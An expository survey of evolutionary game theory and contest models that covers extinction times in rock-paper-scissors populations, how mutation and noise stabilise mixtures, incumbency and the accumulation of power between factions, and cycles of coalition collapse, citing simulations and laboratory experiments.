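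Because the population circles much faster than it drifts, Dobrinevski and Frey averaged over each loop and described the drift with an equation for the product alone. Its predictions closely matched simulations with 1,500 and 3,000 players. At late times, the probability that all three strategies are still present falls as e^(−3t/N). A population that still has all three by then has a constant risk of losing one, about 3/N per unit of time, as it would in a quasi-stationary distribution.

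*Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks* (2010) gives a mean extinction time of 0.54N² for two other rules. If time is counted in single updates, that is 0.54N updates per player, which is consistent with extinction time growing in proportion to N.

Dobrinevski and Frey set out how extinction times depend on the type of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium under the continuous equation | Extinction time for large N | Effect of doubling N |
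|---|---|---|
| attracting | grows exponentially with N | multiplies the time by a factor that itself grows with N |
| neutral | grows as a power of N; in rock-paper-scissors, in proportion to N | doubles the time in rock-paper-scissors |
| repelling | grows as ln N | adds a fixed amount |

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a large enough population escapes extinction. Huang, Chen and Lin (2022), in *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics*, averaged 10,000 simulations for each setting and found that the extinction time is always finite. In their model, a win has a payoff of a and a loss has a payoff of −1. The extinction time divided by N depends only on N|a − 1| and on whether a is above or below 1.

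The sign of an eigenvalue matters only if the population is large enough. With a = 1.01, the mixture is stable under the continuous equation. But in a population of 100, N|a − 1| is only 1, and extinction takes about as long as in the neutral case. In a population of 10,000, N|a − 1| is 100, and the exponential protection against extinction is strong.

Chance can also make a stable mixture look unstable. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) simulated 300 players with a little mutation, in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −0.5. The continuous equation predicts that swings in the strategies' shares die away, but in the simulation random events kept restarting them, at close to the population's natural frequency. According to a linear approximation, each share typically deviates from its equilibrium value by about 8 percentage points. Irregular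 swings like these shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size.

### Diversity that disappears and returns

In an infinite population, no strategy is ever completely lost, even when cycles lead to the boundary. *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair, 2024) studies two competing species that reproduce sexually, where one species' gain is the other's loss. Each gene has two variants, 0 and 1. Mating shuffles the genes much faster than selection changes the variants' shares, so the share of each variant follows a replicator equation.

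The main example is a version of matching pennies played between two species, each with two genes. An animal with genes 00 shows heads and one with 11 shows tails. The first species wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. An animal with mismatched genes, 01 or 10, loses 1/2 to an opponent with matching genes and draws with another mismatched one. Each species would do best with half its members 00 and half 11, but mating would keep producing mismatched animals. The only available equilibrium has both variants of every gene equally common.

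The populations leave this equilibrium from almost every starting point. If both genes in each species start with the same shares, the eigenvalues are 1/4 ± i/2, so a small deviation grows about 23-fold in each cycle. Each species ends up close to having a single genotype, until the losing species switches to the other side of the coin. A variant that is selected against declines at a rate of 1.5 during one stay near a single genotype and recovers at only 0.5 during the next, so each stay lasts about three times as long as the last.

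Rabani and colleagues prove that the combined diversity of the two species, measured by the entropy of their gene shares, falls below any given positive level at arbitrarily late times. They also prove that in this example, and in every such contest without a pure equilibrium, diversity repeatedly exceeds some fixed positive level, for an infinite total time. But if the contest has a strict pure equilibrium, populations that start near it converge to it and permanently lose their diversity.

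The return depends on variants surviving at extremely small shares. In the example, a stay of 20 units of time reduces a variant's share by a factor of about 10¹³. In a population of a million, the last carrier is likely to disappear after about 9 units. Without mutation, the species then keeps its genotype, even when its opponent has evolved the best reply to it. Rabani and colleagues therefore suggest that their model may be valid only for a limited time.

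### How mutation and noise can stabilise a mixture

Mutation can turn a quasi-stable mixture into a stable one. If players of rock-paper-scissors switch from each strategy to each of the others at rate μ, Mobilia shows that the mixture attracts the population when

μ > (b − a)/18.

When wins and losses are equal, any mutation makes the mixture attracting. With a = 1 and b = 1.01, a mutation rate μ of 0.0006 is enough. The rate must exceed about 1/(18c) to offset the drift from discrete steps. In one of Veller and Rajpaul's tournaments, where the three types win 70, 60 and 60 per cent of their favourable bouts, the mixture becomes stable once more than 0.57 per cent of offspring change type.

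A strongly repelling mixture needs a much higher mutation rate to become stable. In the two-species example, each variant would have to change into the other at a rate μ above 1/8. A lower rate can still prevent the permanent loss of a variant, because in a population of N a missing variant reappears after about 1/(Nμ) units of time.

In a finite population, mutation also has to be strong enough to counter random drift. When wins and losses are equal, the typical deviation of each share is about 1/√(27Nμ). With 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, this is about 6 percentage points. To keep it below 5 points, Nμ has to be at least 15.

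For people, Mobilia interprets mutation as switching by players who are not perfectly rational. Under the logit rule, another model of mistakes, the real part of the eigenvalues in rock-paper-scissors is (b − a)/(6η) − 1, where η is the level of noise, so the mixture is stable when

η > (b − a)/6.

With a = 1 and b = 2, η has to exceed 1/6. At η = 1/6, a player choosing between two strategies whose payoffs differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 65 per cent of the time.

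Noise in choice thus pulls the shares towards equality, while chance in a finite population makes them drift until a strategy disappears. Equal shares are the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but in a contest whose equilibrium shares are unequal, noise or mutation also shifts the mixture away from that equilibrium.

Local interaction can also make mixtures last longer. When Huang and colleagues placed players on a two-dimensional grid, where they competed only with neighbours, extinction times grew exponentially with N even when the payoff was 0 for a win and −1 for a loss.

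### Checking whether a mixture will last

A run should last several times the doubling time calculated from the eigenvalues. If the equilibrium uses every strategy, relative entropy shows the drift more clearly than the shares do. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, the product of the shares works equally well.

If the contest is continuous and only the computer simulation uses steps, halving the step size shows how much of the drift the steps cause. With a = 1 and b = 1.01, a small deviation grows at a rate of 0.0101 when c = 20 and 0.0059 when c = 40. Doubling the second figure and subtracting the first gives 0.0017, the rate in the continuous equation. *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that in matching pennies under the exponential rule, relative entropy becomes large within a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η here is the step size. Seeing the drift may therefore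 take four times as many steps when the step size is halved.

Halving the step also reveals overshooting. *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) examines a two-strategy rule that adds the replicator equation's rate of change to the current share at each step. For Hawk-Dove, the mixture is stable under this rule if V(C − V)/(2C) < 2. With V = 2 and C = 4 the left-hand side is 0.5, but if both values are more than four times as large, the population starts to alternate between two shares. Still larger payoffs lead to longer cycles and then to chaos. When the contest takes place in rounds or generations, however, the steps are part of the model and the modeller should not change them.

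**Varying the population size**, N, helps test whether a mixture is stable. Each size needs many simulations because extinction times vary widely between runs. If doubling N doubles the average extinction time, the mixture is neutral or the population is still too small to tell. In rock-paper-scissors, the attracting and repelling cases can be told apart only when N|a − b| is well above 1.

Whether a mixture is effectively permanent depends on the time scale of interest. With a = 1, b = 1.01 and an initial deviation of 1 percentage point, the mixture stays within 10 points of equilibrium for about 1,380 units of time. If one unit is a year, a firm can treat the mixture as permanent, but if one unit is a day, it lasts less than four years. In a population of 1,000 it would probably end sooner, because chance alone removes a strategy in a time on the order of the population size, N.

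## When winning one contest helps to win the next

In the contests so far, winning one gave a player no advantage in the next. But a party that wins an election can use its office to campaign, and an army that takes a province can tax it. When winning brings power, a small lead may fade, last, or grow until one side has nearly everything. The outcome depends on how much past success counts and on whether stronger players also put in more effort.

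### The power-update rule

Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets (2021), in *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society*, model factions that compete repeatedly for power. Let fⱼ be faction j's share of all power (not a payoff, as in earlier equations) and eⱼ its effort. After the contest, its share is

next fⱼ = eⱼ(1 − ε + εfⱼ)/Σₖ eₖ(1 − ε + εfₖ).

This is a Tullock contest with r = 1 in which present power multiplies effort, and the incumbency parameter ε, between 0 and 1, determines how strong this effect is. Tverskoi and colleagues interpret a low ε as the effect of the rule of law, checks and balances and democratic institutions, which stop powerful groups from bending the rules in their favour.

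At ε = 0, present power drops out of the formula and only effort counts. At ε = 1, the rule becomes

next fⱼ = fⱼeⱼ/Σₖ fₖeₖ.

This is the discrete replicator equation without a background payoff, with factions in place of strategies and effort in place of payoff. A faction with no power can therefore never gain any, just as a missing strategy never appears. But a faction may choose its effort, whereas the payoffs in a replicator model follow from the game and the current shares, so the equation alone does not show where power will end up.

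When ε is between 0 and 1, the rule is the same equation with mutation. With n factions, it works as if each faction gave up a fraction

m = n(1 − ε)/[n(1 − ε) + ε]

of its power before the contest and all of them shared the proceeds equally. With two factions, m is 67 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 18 per cent at ε = 0.9. With ten factions and ε = 0.9, it is 53 per cent, so the same ε gives past power less influence when more factions compete.

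### Two factions with 60 and 40 per cent of the power

Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, illustrate the rule with two players who hold 0.6 and 0.4 of the power and spend the same amount. At ε = 0 they are equal after one contest, and at ε = 1 they keep 0.6 and 0.4. The table adds the case in which each faction's effort is proportional to its power, and shows the stronger faction's share:

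| Effort | ε | Start | After 1 contest | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| equal | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| equal | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| proportional to power | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| proportional to power | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| proportional to power | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

In the last row, power affects the odds twice, through effort and through ε, so the odds square in each contest. They go from 3:2 to 9:4, then 81:16, then 6561:256. In the fourth row, the lead lasts even though ε is zero, because the stronger faction's greater effort preserves it.

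### When a lead grows

Dividing one faction's new share by another's gives the general condition. Faction 1's lead over faction 2 grows if

e₁/e₂ > f₁(1 − ε + εf₂)/[f₂(1 − ε + εf₁)].

The lead persists if the two sides are equal and shrinks if the left side is smaller. To keep a 60–40 lead, the stronger faction must put in 50 per cent more effort than its rival at ε = 0, 31 per cent more at ε = 0.5, and the same effort at ε = 1.

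Whether it will do so depends on what determines effort. Suppose first that two factions compete for a prize worth V, which they divide in proportion to their new power, and that each cares only about the current contest. Let w₁ and w₂ be the factors 1 − ε + εf that multiply their efforts. At the equilibrium, both spend

Vw₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂)².

The two sides put in the same effort however unequal their power, because extra effort helps a side that is far ahead as little as it helps one that is far behind. A lead then lasts for ever at ε = 1 and fades at any lower value. The gap halves in about 3.5 contests at ε = 0.9, but takes about 35 at ε = 0.99.

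Leads can grow when factions spend what they have. In the model of Tverskoi and colleagues, a faction's effort is its entire material payoff, which can include a share of jointly produced goods in proportion to its power. In a simplified version with two factions, let each have a fixed income R plus its share of a prize V, and spend it all. A small lead then grows if

ε > 4R/(V + 4R).

With R = V/4, the threshold is 0.5. At ε = 0.8, a lead of 60 to 40 grows to about 93 to 7 and stops there, because the weaker faction's fixed income keeps it in the contest. If neither side has a fixed income, a lead grows at any ε above zero.

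Even when neither side spends more as it gains power, a small cost advantage can accumulate. Bakshi and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Model of Dynamic Conflict in Ethnocracies*, study two ethnic groups that compete for influence over state institutions. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how far the last contest, as opposed to an original political settlement, determines how effective each group's effort is. If s is the second group's power divided by the first's, s₀ is that ratio in the settlement, and effort costs the first group C times as much, then

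next s = C × s₀^(1−θ) × s^θ.

At θ = 1, this is the same as the power-update rule at ε = 1. When θ is below 1, s approaches s₀C^(1/(1−θ)). If the original settlement was equal and C = 1.2, the group with lower costs ends up with 55 per cent of the power at θ = 0, 59 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 86 per cent at θ = 0.9. The original settlement has a permanent effect, whereas a starting lead under the power-update rule fades when effort is equal and ε is below 1.

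Bakshi and Dasgupta also show why protecting the weaker side can postpone a conflict. The two groups spend most when they are evenly matched. If C = 1.2, θ = 0.9 and a settlement gives four-fifths of the power to the group with higher costs, the other group gradually catches up, and total spending rises by about 40 per cent over 14 contests before it begins to fall. Spending can therefore decline because one side has become dominant, so a decline is not evidence that power has become more equal.

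### Power as an asset

In the power-update rule, power is a share, so one faction can gain only what others lose. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, treats it as an asset that everyone can build up at the same time, like weapons, political connections or the capacity to lobby. The model makes these assumptions:

- N lineages each hold between 0 and χ units of power, which wears away at a constant rate unless the holder replaces it.
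- Each generation inherits its predecessor's power, decides how much to add, and then competes for a prize worth 1. It takes no account of later generations.
- Adding power quickly costs more per unit than adding it slowly. Existing power may make further power cheaper, but the results do not depend on this.
- A player with power x wins with a probability proportional to e^(λx), so only differences in power matter. The larger λ is, the more power decides the result.

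If a player wins with probability p, adding power raises p at the rate λp(1 − p). This rate is the player's incentive to add power. It is greatest at p = 0.5 and small for a player who is almost certain to win or lose. Players add power until the cost of another unit equals the incentive. If the cost of even the first unit exceeds the incentive, they let their power wear away.

If three players' chances of winning are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, p(1 − p) is 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, so the strongest has the most reason to invest. But when all three start close together, each has a strong incentive to invest, and rising costs prevent anyone from getting far ahead, so all can reach the maximum. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up. If two start well ahead of the third, they drive each other to the maximum while the third drops out.

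Papazyan proves that only four kinds of outcome are stable in the long run: everyone has the maximum power, everyone has none, a few "oligarchs" have the maximum while the rest have none, or a single "dictator" has all the power. An outcome lasts if those with power gain enough from maintaining their power and those without it would not gain from starting to build some.

One of Papazyan's numerical examples has λ = 4 and χ = 1. At the maximum, maintaining power has a marginal cost of 0.3, while a player with no power would pay 0.75 for the first unit. Applying the stability conditions to this example gives:

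| Long-run outcome | Number of players for which it is stable |
|---|---|
| Equality, everyone at the maximum | 2 to 12 |
| Equality, nobody with any power | 4 or more |
| Oligarchy | 3 to 561, with at most 12 oligarchs and fewer as the number of powerless players rises |
| Dictatorship, dictator below the maximum | 2 to 5 |
| Dictatorship, dictator at the maximum | 6 to 614 |

Papazyan's main theorem is that equality at the maximum always becomes unstable once a society is large enough. With N equally strong players, each wins with probability 1/N, and the incentive to maintain power is λ(N − 1)/N². In the example, this incentive is 1 with two players and 0.36 with ten, but with thirteen it is 0.28, which is below the upkeep cost of 0.3. But a dictator's incentive at first grows with the number of powerless players, because each has a small chance of winning and together they are a threat.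 In the example, the dictator holds 0.60 units of power against one rival and 0.95 against four.

If there is no upper limit on power and the marginal cost of maintaining it levels off at a positive value below λ/4, dictatorship is stable in a society of any size. So is an oligarchy, provided that the oligarchs are few enough to have a strong incentive to keep up with each other. (Papazyan's printed formula allows up to 26 oligarchs if upkeep costs 0.3 and λ = 4, but the paper's own stability condition already fails at 13.)

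Papazyan concludes that power ends up in the hands of a few when large societies leave political competition unchecked, and that present trends towards inequality will not correct themselves. The model supports this only under some conditions. Equality without power also survives in large societies whenever the first unit of power has a positive marginal cost, so a population that starts with little power can stay equal. With a fixed limit on power, even a dictatorship fails in a large enough society, as the table shows. The result also requires short-sighted players. Papazyan finds that if players are patient enough, equality at the maximum becomes the only stable outcome, because the lasting benefit of power outweighs the temporary cost of building it.

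Doubling λ to 8 in the example raises the largest stable group of equals from 12 to 25, because falling slightly behind is then a greater disadvantage. In a society that is already unequal, however, a higher λ makes power count for more and so helps the strongest pull away faster.

### When others avoid the strong

In Papazyan's model, nobody can refuse to compete with the dictator. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) let players choose whom to meet. They simulated 20 players of a Hawk-Dove game over a million rounds. In each round, every player visits one other, and each of the two chooses Hawk or Dove. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 1 and the Dove earns 0.4. Two Doves earn 0.6 each. When two Hawks meet, the higher-ranked player earns a prize w and the other earns nothing.

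The players learn by reinforcement. Each choice becomes more likely the more it has earned, older earnings gradually count for less, and players occasionally choose at random. They learn separately how to behave as a visitor, how to behave as a host, and whom to visit. Foley and colleagues compared three versions of the model, averaging their main results over 200 simulations:

| | Random meetings, fixed ranks | Chosen partners, fixed ranks | Chosen partners, changing ranks |
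|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour when w is high** | top half all Hawks, bottom half all Doves | most hosts give way to visitors; a few top-ranked players always fight | most hosts give way to visitors; players take turns as bullies |
| **Meetings between two Hawks** | 31% | few | about 11% |
| **Who earns most** | high-ranked players | low-ranked players, who attract more visitors | nobody in the long run |

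In the third version, ranks depended on cumulative payoffs and changed every 1,000 rounds. Every player rose and fell, and all spent similar amounts of time at each rank, even though a high rank gave the richest players an advantage in fights.

Once visitors have learned to play Hawk and hosts to play Dove, a player earns 1 from its own visit and 0.4 from each visitor, or 1.4 per round with an average of one visitor. A host that has risen in rank can fight its visitors and earn w from each instead of 0.4, so it gains if w is above 0.4. But the visitors now earn nothing and learn to go elsewhere. The host then earns only the 1 from its own visits, falls in rank and starts losing fights at home. It learns to play Dove again, visitors return, and its rank recovers.

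The cycles begin when w reaches 0.4, which is the payoff to a Dove that meets a Hawk. Larger values of w shorten the cycles because bullying becomes tempting sooner. Isolated bullies lose visitors but keep their power if ranks are fixed, and others cannot isolate bullies if meetings are random.

Foley and colleagues found that the cycles continued even when players learned slowly whom to avoid, but a cycle could then last longer than the simulation, so a player at the top might look permanently dominant. They suggest that this may explain why the rich often get richer in real societies even though people can, in principle, change whom they deal with. Their simulations assume that a bully cannot change the rules of the game or force others to visit. An employer with many competitors fits this assumption better than a government does.

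### Experiments with a carried-over advantage

In *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025) tested a simple form of incumbency with 80 participants at the University of Alabama. In each contest, two participants competed for a prize of 1,000 lab dollars by buying raffle tickets at 1 lab dollar each. Every contest started afresh in half the sessions, while in the rest the winner carried three-fifths of the tickets they had just bought into the next contest. Each participant played four rounds of 12 contests, with a new opponent in each round.

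| | No carryover, theory | No carryover, observed | Winner carries over, theory | Winner carries over, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last winner's spending | 250 | not reported separately | 174 | 498 |
| Last loser's spending | 250 | not reported separately | 277 | 499 |
| Pair's total, first two rounds | 500 | 694 | 452 | 957 |
| Pair's total, last two rounds | 500 | 644 | 452 | 1,038 |

The observed figures leave out the first contest of each round, when nobody had an advantage. In theory, incumbents use their advantage to save money, spending so much less than challengers that they win only just over half the time. In the experiment, incumbents and challengers spent almost the same amount, so the extra tickets gave incumbents a real advantage. At the average spending levels, an incumbent would win about 61 per cent of contests and keep the position for about 2.6 contests on average,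 compared with 2 if the chances were even. By the last two rounds, pairs spent more than the prize was worth.

Heavy spending by incumbents discouraged challengers, who spent about 17 lab dollars less for every extra 100 that the incumbent had spent in the previous contest, and 27 less in the last two rounds. There was no such effect without carryover. Deck and colleagues also write that incumbents retaliated against challengers who had spent heavily, but the evidence is weak. Incumbents did respond more positively than challengers, but they raised their spending by only 4 lab dollars per extra 100, which is not statistically different from zero.

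The higher spending may depend on giving the advantage to only one player. Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues (2004), in *Multi-period rent-seeking contests with carryover*, tested contests in which a player's effort also counted in later periods, whether or not that player had won. Participants moved their effort to earlier periods, as theory predicts, and spent less in total than in similar contests without carryover. Making the incumbent too strong can also reduce spending. In Dietz and Eitel's model, from *Endogenous Incumbency in Repeated Contests*, contestants spend the most when the incumbent's advantage only partly discourages the challenger.

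None of these experiments tests whether power accumulates indefinitely. In the Alabama experiment, the advantage depended only on the last contest, so a single loss gave it to the other player. At ε = 1, by contrast, a faction's current power depends on its entire history of relative effort.

Elections provide some evidence over longer periods. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, examined all presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945. National winners were more likely on average to retain power beyond their term, but the effect was short-lived. It was large in Africa, North America and Western Europe, and weak or reversed elsewhere. A short-lived advantage fits the power-update rule, under which a lead fades when effort is equal and ε is below 1. But the rule does not fit the reversals, because with equal effort it never turns a lead into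 a disadvantage.

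## How coalitions in repeated contests form and collapse

Contestants can often gain by joining forces. Allies avoid losses from fighting each other, and together they can produce things that none could produce alone, such as an irrigation system. But they have to divide the gains. If each member's share depends on its power, and members win power in a contest, they have a reason to use the gains to fight each other. Models of such coalitions differ in how players change strategy (by replicator dynamics, best response or reinforcement) and in what carries over from one round to the next.

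### Joining and leaving

The simplest case uses only the replicator equation, and only the strategies' shares carry over. An example is the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, plus a "coalitionist" who recognises other coalitionists, shares the prize with them and fights everyone else. Coalitionists earn 1 against each other, −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, so they do as well as a Hawk against outsiders. While they are rare they seldom meet each other, so they have almost no advantage. But if they start as 1 per cent of a population with equal numbers of Hawks and Doves, they make up half of it after about 50 units of time, and then take over. Everyone then earns 1, twice as much as in the Hawk-Dove mixture.

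Suppose some players pass for coalitionists but also fight other members. Such an impostor earns 2 against an honest member, who earns nothing, and −1 against another impostor. These are the Hawk and Dove payoffs, so members are playing the original contest again, and the average payoff falls back to 0.5.

Members can also leave openly. The economist Santiago Sánchez-Pagés found that a coalition's stability depends on what the others do after a defection. Suppose five players can share a prize of 100 peacefully, for 20 each, or compete for it in a Tullock contest with r = 1. If one leaves and the other four also split up, each competes alone and earns 4 on average, so the player who left is worse off. If the other four stay together, each chooses its own effort but would receive only a quarter of the prize if the group won, so they make little effort. The player who left spends 16, wins 80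 per cent of the time and earns 64 on average.

The threat of collapse can therefore hold a coalition together, but only if members foresee the collapse. Players who follow a simple best-response rule do not foresee it, because they assume that everyone else will keep playing the same strategy.

### How one departure leads to others

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States*, apply this short-sighted best response to factions within a state. Each of N factions produces 1/N of the total resources. Factions that cooperate pool what they produce and divide it in proportion to their power. A faction that defects keeps what it produces but incurs a penalty w. Power carries over to the next round and grows with the resources a faction receives. Defectors gain extra power because they have stood up to the state.

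In *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2013), a faction leaves if its share of the pool would be less than 1/N − w, which means that its power is less than (1 − wN) times the average power of the factions still cooperating. When a weak faction leaves, the average among the others rises, and so does the minimum power at which a faction does better by staying.

Suppose there are five factions and a defector keeps 16 per cent of total resources instead of 20. A faction then leaves if it has less than 80 per cent of the cooperators' average power. In the first of two states, the factions hold 24, 22, 21, 18 and 15 per cent of the power. In the second, they hold 33, 18.5, 17, 16.5 and 15 per cent.

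| Factions still cooperating | First state: weakest member's power | First state: minimum needed to stay | Second state: weakest member's power | Second state: minimum needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15, leaves | 16 | 15, leaves | 16 |
| 4 | 18, stays | 17 | 16.5, leaves | 17 |
| 3 | – | – | 17, leaves | 18.3 |
| 2 | – | – | 18.5, leaves | 20.6 |

The weakest faction has the same power in both states and leaves for the same reason. In the first state, no other faction follows it. In the second, its departure starts a *defection cascade*, in which each departure causes the next, until the leader is alone. The weakest faction ends up with 16 per cent of the resources instead of 15, and all the others are worse off than before the cascade, including the three that followed it.

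The cascade is one of four phases in a repeating cycle:

1. **Cooperation.** Powerful factions receive more resources, which make them more powerful still. While everyone cooperates, the difference between a faction's power and the average grows exponentially. Weak factions may leave one at a time without starting a cascade.
2. **Collapse.** Once enough factions are close to the minimum, one departure sets off a cascade.
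3. **Defection.** The defectors gain power at the leader's expense, and power becomes more equal.
4. **Recovery.** When the leader is weak enough, the strongest defector does better by rejoining. That makes rejoining attractive to others, and cooperation returns in a cascade of its own.

Lawson and Oak calculate how long the phases can last if all factions except the leader are equally strong. Many of their simulations use 11 factions and a penalty of 2 per cent of total resources. With these parameters, cooperation begins when the leader has 13.5 per cent of the power and ends about 150 units of time later, when the leader has 29 per cent. The defection phase lasts about 45 units.

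Inequality grows during cooperation because of an assumption in the model's power rule. To keep total power constant, Lawson and Oak subtract the same amount from every faction. If each faction instead lost power in proportion to what it had, inequality would stay constant while everyone cooperated and would not build up to a collapse.

### Strong leaders and weak members

Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is at the height of its power. This is true in their cycle, because the leader's power peaks just before the collapse. But the timing of the collapse depends on how many members are close to leaving, not on the leader's power alone. In the five-faction example, nobody leaves if the leader has 33 per cent and the other four have 16.75 per cent each. A rival state whose leader has only 24 per cent loses a member if its weakest faction has 15 per cent.

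Without precise historical data to fit, Lawson and Oak tested whether the cycle survives changes to the model. It appeared for every number of factions above two and for every valid size of penalty. They then added chance and habit:

| Change to the model | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance affects gains in power | same cycle | leaders change and timing becomes irregular, then states rarely form |
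| Factions are reluctant to change their decision | slightly longer cycle | leaders change, then complete collapses stop |
| Factions make random errors | same cycle | collapses are less clear-cut, then no lasting state includes everyone |
| The effects of defection weaken with distance from the capital | collapse may spread inwards or outwards | the state may have a maximum size |

The cycle also survived when only one faction at a time could change its decision. When errors persisted, giving each faction a steady bias for or against the state, cooperation and collapse alternated even if the errors were large. Sudden collapse is therefore a more robust prediction than regular timing. However, all these versions assume that power tends to accumulate, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. The state also has few ways to save itself, since a leader cannot limit its own power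 to keep others from leaving or eliminate the first rebels before a cascade begins.

Far-sighted factions can do better. Lawson and Oak compare two long-term strategies for a pair of factions. A passive faction accepts the weaker position for a while, and an aggressive one cooperates only as the leader. A faction does best when it is aggressive and its rival is passive. It does next best when both are passive and take turns as leader, worse when it is passive and its rival is aggressive, and worst when both are aggressive.

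Lawson and Oak's payoff ranking is that of Hawk-Dove, because the best reply to an aggressive faction is to be passive. They call this a form of the prisoners' dilemma, but in that game aggression is the better choice whatever the other side does. With Hawk-Dove payoffs, the replicator equation would lead the two strategies to coexist in a single population. If the two sides were separate populations, one would become aggressive and the other passive.

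### When bigger gains shrink the coalition

Lawson and Oak's factions divide a fixed amount, but in the model of Tverskoi and colleagues, the source of the power-update rule, cooperation produces something extra. Individuals first decide whether to contribute to their own group's output. Each group then either keeps that output or invests it in a joint project with other groups, which divide the product according to their power. How much power carries over between rounds depends on the incumbency parameter ε. Individuals and groups both follow a best-response rule, but in most simulations each has only a one-in-four chance of reconsidering in any round.

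As ε rises, the coalition shrinks. Groups with little power receive too small a share of the joint product and leave, and when ε is high enough only one group remains in the project. When ε is low, a more valuable joint product attracts more groups. At intermediate values of ε, the coalition first grows and then shrinks to a single group as the product becomes more valuable, because a larger product also gives the strongest group more to spend on power. Policies that raise the gains from cooperation could therefore backfire where powerful groups can bend the rules.

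However, inequality does not always reduce output. Tverskoi and colleagues found that, among groups of equal size, total production was highest when all groups cooperated and one dominant group made an unusually large effort.

Most simulations settled down, but two kinds of cycle occurred:

- When ε is small, the coalition usually includes every group, but the number of people contributing in each group rises and falls. Power fluctuates with it, and different groups take turns at the top. Tverskoi and colleagues compare this to changes of government in a democracy.
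- When ε is intermediate, one group stays on top. As it grows stronger, a weaker member's share becomes too small, and that member leaves. The joint product falls, which weakens the dominant group, until the strongest of the outsiders finds it worthwhile to rejoin.

Models in which each faction acts as a single player produce a full cycle of cooperation and mass defection, but this cycle is not inevitable. Tverskoi and colleagues conclude that a society in which individuals act independently is more stable. When only some of a group's members change their behaviour, the group's output changes slightly, whereas a faction that acts as one moves all its resources at once. But their model also adds production inside each group, which gives groups a source of support outside the coalition. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of independent decisions from that of the extra production.

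The best-response rule may also make some coalitions look stable. At fairly high ε, weak members sometimes stay even though outsiders have more power. Such a group would gain by leaving only if it also persuaded more of its own members to contribute, but under this rule players consider one change at a time, so they never try both together.

### How much incumbency a coalition can survive

Rosokha and colleagues find the value of ε at which a coalition of equals becomes unstable. In their model, players choose how much to spend on the contest for power instead of spending everything they have. Power again carries over, and each player best-responds to the others' most recent choices.

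A short calculation gives the condition. Suppose n players cooperate and their joint product is worth W to them in the next round. A player who ends up with a share p of the power spends Wp(1 − p) on winning it. With two players, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so they spend equal amounts even if their power differs. With three or more, each player starts with at most a third, and in that range p(1 − p) rises with p. A player slightly ahead therefore spends more than the others, and ε multiplies the effect of that spending. If spending settles before power changes again, each contest multiplies a small lead by

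ε(n − 1)/[n − ε(n − 1)].

| ε | Two cooperators | Three cooperators | Four cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The lead shrinks if this factor is below 1, which requires

ε < n/[2(n − 1)].

Rosokha and colleagues prove that this condition is enough to make the coalition stable against small disturbances when n is 2 or 3. A coalition of two is stable for any ε below 1, and a coalition of three for any ε below 0.75. In their simulations, a coalition of four was stable for ε below 2/3. The condition does not involve the benefits or costs of cooperation, which determine only whether a cooperative equilibrium exists.

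In their theory, five or more cooperators are also unstable at any ε, but for a different reason. If everyone spends slightly too much, each player's best reply is to cut back, and because all cut back at once, they overshoot. With five players, each correction is 1.5 times as large as the original error. Players who adjusted their spending gradually would avoid this, so the limit of four members may be due more to the learning rule than to how coalitions work.

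With the parameters of their experiment, a small loss of power by one player can break up a coalition of three at ε = 1. In each round, a player receives 60 points for not cooperating and 110 if all three cooperate with equal power. But each player spends about 42 points on the contest at the cooperative equilibrium, which leaves less than 10 of the 50 points gained. After allowing for this spending, a player needs about 31 per cent of the power to gain from cooperating, and an equal share is only 33 per cent.

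If three players start with 36, 33 and 31 per cent, the weakest can expect about 29 per cent after the next contest, so it stops cooperating. The other two cannot produce enough by themselves to cover their costs, so they stop too. At ε = 0, the same starting differences would disappear after one contest in which spending had settled.

### Coalitions of three in the laboratory

Rosokha and colleagues tested this with 288 participants at Purdue University. Half the sessions used ε = 0 and half used ε = 1. In half of the sessions at each value, each decision-maker was one person. In the other half, each was a pair of people who stayed together throughout, could chat, and had to agree on every choice. Each match had three decision-makers and lasted eight rounds on average. In each round, they first chose whether to cooperate and then how much to spend on power.

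The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative in matches 6 to 10, after participants had gained some experience:

| | First round of a match | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, ε = 0 | 87% | 48% |
| Individuals, ε = 1 | 55% | 24% |
| Pairs, ε = 0 | 78% | 37% |
| Pairs, ε = 1 | 70% | 31% |

A strong incumbency advantage halved cooperation among individuals but made a difference of only six percentage points among pairs. At ε = 1, cooperation fell towards zero during a match, but the averages remained well above zero, although Rosokha and colleagues write that cooperation broke down to zero. Cooperation also fell during matches at ε = 0, where the theory allows a stable coalition of all three, so incumbency cannot be the only cause of the decline.

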